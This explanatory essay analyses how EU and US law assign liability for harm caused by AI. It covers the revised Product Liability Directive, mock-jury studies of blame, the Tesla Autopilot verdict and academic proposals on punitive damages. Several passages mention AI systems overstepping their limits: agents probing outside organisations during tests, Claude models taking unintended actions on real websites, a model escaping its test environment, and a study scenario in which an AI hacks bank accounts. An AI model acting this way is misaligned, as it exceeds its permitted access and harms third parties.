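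The AI Act is not a substitute for the directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, points out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Soares (2026) reports his argument in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, along with the Commission's defence from Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant.

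The split does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative who wrote Parliament's 2020 resolution calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, counts Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Incidents in which AI agents reportedly probed outside organisations during tests have made those gaps more visible.

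A July 2025 study for the European Parliament, described in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, found neither directive sufficient for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime. Reviving the 2022 text would not create one, because victims would still need to establish someone's fault.

### When an AI product is defective

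The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) starts from a different principle. Recital 2 describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to fairly apportion the risks of modern technological production. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the articles.) Later recitals also appeal to fair apportionment to justify leaving the burden of proof with the claimant and excusing manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered.

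Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. This applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

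Article 7 defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so one user's nervousness does not raise it, and manufacturers cannot excuse an unsafe design with a long list of warnings. European claimants need not identify a reasonable alternative design, as most American claimants who challenge a design must.

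Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. This matters for Matthias's robot dog, whose manufacturer could attribute the harm to what the dog learned after the sale. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts can hold the manufacturer liable without deciding whether it is to blame.

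However, the manufacturer does not have to pay for every accident. Even after A takes its precaution, its system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing harm each year. If the public is entitled to expect nothing safer, an accident does not make the system defective. It is unclear how courts will decide what level of safety the public can expect from AI. They might compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver or with other self-driving cars, and the choice could decide many claims. Article 7 provides only that a better product on the market is not enough by itself to make an older one defective.

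### Proving the defect

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 provides several rebuttable presumptions.

A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. In Dickinson's example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle, the victim could cite the swerve as the malfunction without finding out whether the code or the training data was responsible. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

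Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her damage, depending on which she has trouble proving. Under recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its characteristics make her case hard to prove.

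These rules resemble the aids to proof in the abandoned AI Liability Directive, but they help more victims. The directive would have made it easier to link an injury to a proven fault, whereas Article 10 makes it easier to link an injury to a defect, which a product can have even if its manufacturer was careful.

### Defects nobody could discover

A manufacturer can escape liability through the development risk defence in Article 11 if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. If the manufacturer's engineers missed a flaw that a specialist laboratory could have found, the defence fails, even if no reasonable company would have paid for the laboratory's tests. The manufacturer then pays for harm that the victim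 would have borne under a negligence rule.

The defence matters most where nobody could have found the flaw. How widely it applies to AI may depend on how courts describe the defect. Suppose that A's system fails on an unusual combination of inputs that no existing test could have revealed. A has a good defence if the court describes the defect as that specific failure, but will struggle if the court describes it as a general tendency to behave dangerously in unfamiliar conditions, because engineers have long known that learned systems can do this.

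The dispute over Matthias's knowledge condition had the same structure, since a maker may know the odds of an accident without knowing which accident will happen. Recital 32 supports the broad description. But if courts always adopted it, the defence would rarely protect the maker of a learning system, and a recital cannot remove a defence that an article provides. The narrow description seems more likely to prevail for a truly novel failure, though only court rulings will settle this.

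Article 18 lets countries depart from the defence. They may keep existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the rules serve the public interest and are proportionate. They must notify the Commission of a new rule and wait six months, or until the Commission gives its non-binding opinion if that comes sooner. A legislature could therefore make manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, for example, pay for undiscoverable defects, and a victim's compensation may depend on the country where the accident happened.

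### Updates after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11 of the directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates retains control. It is not liable for an owner's failure to install an update, and the directive creates no separate duty to issue updates.

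A manufacturer's control over a product after release may also extend the period over which courts judge the development risk defence. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, which could be read as letting the manufacturer choose the earlier date, but Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. Under the recital's wording, a manufacturer that can still repair its product has to keep up with new scientific knowledge.

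A's accident could then change B's legal position if it reveals a flaw that nobody could have found before. A can use the defence against the first victim. But if B, which has sold an identical system, can send a repair and does not, it will have trouble using the defence against anyone injured later. The first victim may therefore be the only one who goes without compensation.

### Who can claim, and for what

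Only natural persons have a right to compensation under Article 5, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes and the defective product itself. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. Manufacturers cannot limit their liability to victims by contract.

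Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault if a defective agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money. The rules also do not cover an employer who carelessly uses a sound hiring system to reject applicants, because the employer did not make the system.

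The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with many of these claims, since it covered any type of victim and any damage that national law recognised, and applied to users as well as providers. Because it was withdrawn, such victims must prove fault and causation under national law without the presumptions it would have introduced.

The Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like a phone charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison of the two is a weak argument for a new act to cover injuries from marketed products. Her argument for covering testing is stronger. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. An unreleased model that causes damage from a laboratory outside the EU therefore appears to fall outside the rules.

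A valid claim is also worth little against a bankrupt developer, and the directive does not require insurance. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against an importer or, in some cases, another business in the supply chain. If nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent, Article 8 permits countries to compensate victims of defective products through special schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could resemble the pool that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed, but no country has to create one.

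### A careful developer and an unforeseeable harm

If A did everything a reasonable developer would do and its system still injured someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, the AI Liability Directive would not have helped the victim. She might recover damages under the Product Liability Directive, because the best available methods may have been able to reveal the defect even though a reasonable developer could not have foreseen the harm. The table assumes €10 million of harm from personal injury and, in the middle column, national law that requires fault.

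| What happened | AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A breached a legal duty of care that probably influenced the output | A pays unless it rebuts the presumption | A pays if the system was defective |
| A took reasonable care but missed a defect that the best science could have revealed | The victim bears the loss | A pays |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | The victim bears the loss | The victim bears the loss, unless national law removes the defence |
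| The system was as safe as the public may expect | The victim bears the loss | The victim bears the loss |

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for part of the harm that occurs despite careful development. That share depends on how often careful developers miss discoverable defects, and there are no judgments under the new rules yet to estimate it from.

### Products and national laws from 9 December 2026

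Under a correction published in May 2026, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. It was disputed whether software counted as a product under the old rules, so a person injured by an AI system released in 2025 may have a harder case than someone injured by a similar system released after the cutoff. A major update could bring an old system under the new rules, because a substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, counts as a new release under recital 40.

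Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt laws implementing the revised Product Liability Directive. One country had done so by about the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft laws in only about a third of the member states. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

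A directive generally binds states rather than private companies. If a country is late to implement it, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim usually cannot enforce the directive against a developer. Unless Austria makes a late law retroactive, someone injured in Salzburg by an AI product released on 9 December may have weaker rights than someone injured by the same product a few kilometres away in Bavaria.

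## Experiments, court cases and incidents

In an American tort trial, a jury often decides who was at fault and, in most states, what percentage of the fault each party bears. AI complicates this because jurors may blame the system itself, which owns nothing and cannot be sued.

### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they had placed on an AI system. They had 199 people in the United States each judge two of four fictional accidents. In one, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other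 three.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, giving 97 answers to analyse. In 71 of these (73%), the share of blame assigned to the victim, the user or both rose when the AI was excluded. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against a benchmark in which the company takes on all the blame previously assigned to the AI.

Part of the rise occurs because the remaining shares must still add up to 100% once the AI's share is removed. Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If she then removes the AI's share and scales up the other three in proportion, the victim's share becomes about 12% and the user's 41%, though she thinks no worse of either. Measured against proportional scaling, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant who started from those figures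 ended with 25% for the victim and 45% for the user, and lowered the company's share to 30%.

The choice of benchmark depends on whether an AI system more closely resembles an employee or an insolvent defendant. An employer is liable for an employee's entire share of fault, which supports the 73% figure. When a defendant is insolvent, American courts that reallocate its share usually divide it in proportion to fault, which supports the 27% figure.

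Small shifts in a party's percentage of fault can be expensive because of what Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs, the thresholds at which the victim's compensation drops to zero or a defendant becomes liable for all the compensatory damages.

| Rule | Where the cliff is | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Victim has any fault | Victim recovers nothing |
| Modified comparative negligence | Victim has 50% or more | Victim recovers nothing |
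| Joint and several liability | Defendant has any fault | Defendant may have to pay for everyone at fault |
| Modified joint and several liability | Defendant has 51% or more | Defendant may have to pay for everyone at fault |

If leakage raised the share of fault assigned to developer A's victim from 0% to 2%, she would lose €200,000 of her €10 million under ordinary comparative negligence, which reduces damages only in proportion to fault, but the full €10 million under contributory negligence.

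Jurors who know about a cliff might adjust their findings to keep a victim on the favourable side of it. To test this, researchers taught some participants a rule with a cliff and others only rules without one, then let everyone revise their fault percentages while a calculator showed what each party would pay. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cliff, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Across all four rules, learning about the cliff made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but the effect was not statistically significant for any single rule. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

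Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. The evidence is decent but limited. Most participants who learned of that rule had first found the company faultless, and very few of them then assigned it any fault. But nobody told them whether the user could afford to pay. A juror who suspects that an injured person will otherwise get nothing has a much stronger motive to find the company 1% at fault.

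### Who people think caused the harm

Before dividing fault, a court has to decide who caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of 50 to about 160 people each in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks bank accounts to do so. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100 on separate scales, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

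When the AI itself chose to hack accounts, participants gave it an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. The ratings were similar whether the AI chose only the method or also decided to seek money and power. Participants judged people more harshly than machines for the same decision. A human who hacked accounts after an AI had told him to make money was rated 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same role.

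Another study added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in both. Courts would usually treat a knowing release as worse, but the study didn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge, because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and only asked for money in the second. Adding the developer also lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

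The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user did the same thing in both cases. The 50 came from an earlier group of participants, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. Even so, a defendant's lawyer would have good reason to describe the system in as many parts as possible.

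These participants blamed the machine heavily and also held its developer responsible, so they did not behave as if they faced a responsibility gap. This is evidence of how people react, but it does not settle whether anyone in the story met the conditions for moral responsibility.

### Careful defendants and bad outcomes

The developer in that experiment was careless. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (2014), Sanders, Kugler and colleagues asked whether people would also make a careful person pay. None of their four studies involved AI.

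In the first experiment, with 84 participants, a chemist's small glue factory released a toxic chemical that caused a neighbour's stroke. Even when a part had failed through no fault of the chemist, 88% of participants wanted him to pay the medical costs if the factory stood among homes, and 61% if it stood among other factories. In the second experiment, with 76 participants, a careful builder's truck hit a hidden spike, left the road and struck a cyclist. Here 71% made the builder pay at least part of the bill, compared with 83% if toxic solvents spilling from the truck caused the injury.

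Sanders and colleagues then tested a case in which none of the usual arguments for strict liability applied. A careful cyclist, riding on his own time, blew a tyre and hit another cyclist. In both runs of the study, with 198 and 256 people, 39% of those who read this version made him pay something. The average award was 20% of the bill. Across all versions of the story, most of those who imposed liability explained that he had caused the accident, even though he had not been careless.

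The fourth study, with 235 people, tested whether people still hold such views after legal instruction. Half the participants imagined themselves as jurors and read that American courts require negligence for liability in such cases. The table gives the percentage in each group who imposed full or partial liability on a careful defendant.

| Accident | No instruction | Told of the negligence rule |
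|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hits cyclist | 46% | 7% |
| Private truck hits cyclist | 58% | 13% |
| Company truck hits cyclist | 43% | 17% |
| Railway leaks toxic chemical | 83% | 44% |

Some participants doubted that the railway had been careful, but 30% of the mock jurors who thought it completely innocent still made it pay. Developer A, after taking its precaution, looks more like the railway than the cyclist because it runs a business, its technology is unfamiliar, and its victims impose no similar risk on it. Many people would probably want A to pay for residual harm, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment with AI.

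All of these accidents ended in injury, so the studies do not compare an unlucky agent with a lucky one. The philosopher Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery made that comparison in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019). People who judged both agents side by side mostly blamed them equally. When separate groups each judged only one agent, the one who had caused harm received more blame. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń traced this effect to hindsight in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, published in 2023. A bad outcome made people think that harm had been more probable, and therefore that the agent had been more negligent.

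Like the group that sees one case, a court hears about A but never about B. If €10 million of harm makes a risk of 1 in 2,000 look like 1 in 50, jurors may decide that A should have done more and, under a negligence rule, make A pay for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. The earlier calculation that negligence and strict liability give developers the same incentive rests on the assumption that courts do not make this mistake.

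Findings like these can be used to test theories that claim to describe ordinary morality. Sanders and colleagues use theirs to argue against the view, held by Goldberg and Zipursky among others, that every tort is a wrong. They also argue that people respect the law more when it matches their own sense of justice. But a survey cannot establish what is fair, because people's judgments can change with what they are told or shown, and deciding which judgments to trust requires an argument about fairness. A short instruction cut support for liability from 58% to 21% across the four accidents, and Kneer's participants judged the same conduct differently depending on whether they saw one case or two.

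### A Florida verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. He hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

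In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are 33% of a total loss of $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total award against Tesla.

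Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla added $1.29 million to what it owed. Under full joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have claimed the entire $129 million from Tesla, however small its share.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending that July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

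Much of the dispute concerns punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The percentages alone do not establish this, because a company can behave very badly and still have the smaller share of fault if someone else behaved worse. The foundation also claims that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible, which would support its conclusion if the court accepted it.

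The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek reports that, if the court does not, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times "the net compensatory damages". That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the loss, but it would not reduce the award if it were based on the whole $129 million loss.

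Resultant luck affected both McGee and Tesla, but the jury found both at fault, so the verdict does not show what a careful manufacturer would owe.

### California's rule on autonomy

McGee was at the wheel and admitted looking for his phone. When an AI agent acts without supervision, the company behind it might argue that the machine acted on its own. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

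AB 316 does not create strict liability. A claimant in California must still prove negligence, a defect or whatever else her claim requires. Developer A could not defend itself by arguing that its system acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the system did. Developers can therefore still use much of the excuse that Matthias gave to the makers of learning machines, as an argument about foreseeability.

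The statute also does not assign the AI's share of the blame to its developer. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some of the blame shifted to victims and users after the researchers had ruled out blaming the AI. A defendant in California can still invite jurors to blame the user or the victim.

### Dangerous conduct that does little damage

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It described the impact as minimal.

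Compensation law does little about risky acts that cause little harm, because damages are based on the loss. If an AI agent enters a website it should have left alone and the owner spends €2,000 on repairs, the claim is worth about €2,000, less than a lawyer would charge to bring it. The sum is the same whether the chance of a disaster was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. If the owner loses nothing, there is usually no negligence claim.

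Existing rules also leave gaps in what counts as a legal wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover a model that escapes from its test environment if the company uses it only internally. Negligence law covers such a model, but offers no redress for some conduct that American computer-crime law may prohibit. He suggests that courts could use the criminal statute to define the duties developers owe to others.

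In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. He aims to address uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so great that no developer or insurer could pay for it. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would award them without either when a harm is small enough to compensate but reveals a much larger danger.

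Suppose that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of harm, and that its developer and insurer can pay at most €10 billion. The expected harm is €100 million, but the expected payment is only €1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to prevent the other €99 million of expected harm. Now suppose that the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident first. Punitive damages of €990 million for that accident would raise the expected payment by €99 million, making it equal to the expected harm.

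This would also reduce the role of luck, because the developer would pay in one case in ten instead of one in 10,000. A careless developer whose system never causes even a minor accident would still pay nothing.

The calculation is much harder in practice. A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. It would also need to know that the minor accident and the catastrophe share a cause. American constitutional law also limits punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The punitive award against Tesla was less than five times the compensatory damages it was ordered to pay, and it is already being challenged. An award of €990 million on top of a €2,000 repair bill would be very unlikely to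 stand.

### The limits of paying afterwards

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort rule for the most advanced AI, but he considers any liability after the event inadequate and in some respects perverse. His main concern is that society depends on AI companies to find out how dangerous their systems are, yet a company that investigates may produce evidence for the people who sue it. He thinks strict liability and negligence each worsen this problem in a different way. Under strict liability, for example, admitting that a system caused the harm may be enough to lose the case, whereas under negligence the damaging evidence is a test report showing that the company knew of the risk. Weil's proposal would give developers more reason to hide accidents, because a developer that concealed the €2,000 accident could save €990 million.

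Liability also loses its deterrent effect once the harm exceeds what a company owns, and it can then reward recklessness. A company worth €5 billion might learn that it will probably owe €20 billion. If it stops work, its owners are left with nothing. If it rushes out a new model with a 10% chance of earning €30 billion, they have a 10% chance of keeping €15 billion after paying the claim. In the other 90% of cases, they lose nothing more, even if the new model causes harm. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI company in financial trouble might race ahead for this reason.

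He suggests several ways legislatures could improve the incentives. Developers could owe extra damages if they failed to look for a harm, disclose it or hire independent auditors. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had neglected a precaution that a comparable developer used. If B had taken the €4,000 precaution and A had not, A's directors could be personally liable under that last rule, but only after a catastrophe.

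Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants independent parties, public or private, to have legal power to check developers' work in advance. An inspector who found that both A and B had skipped the precaution could require both to take it, before luck determined whether either caused harm. Inspection works less well for dangers that nobody yet understands, and Ramakrishnan accepts that these include some of the worst risks from AI. In 2024 he cited this lack of understanding as a reason to rely on tort law and wrote that direct regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because, he says, highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.
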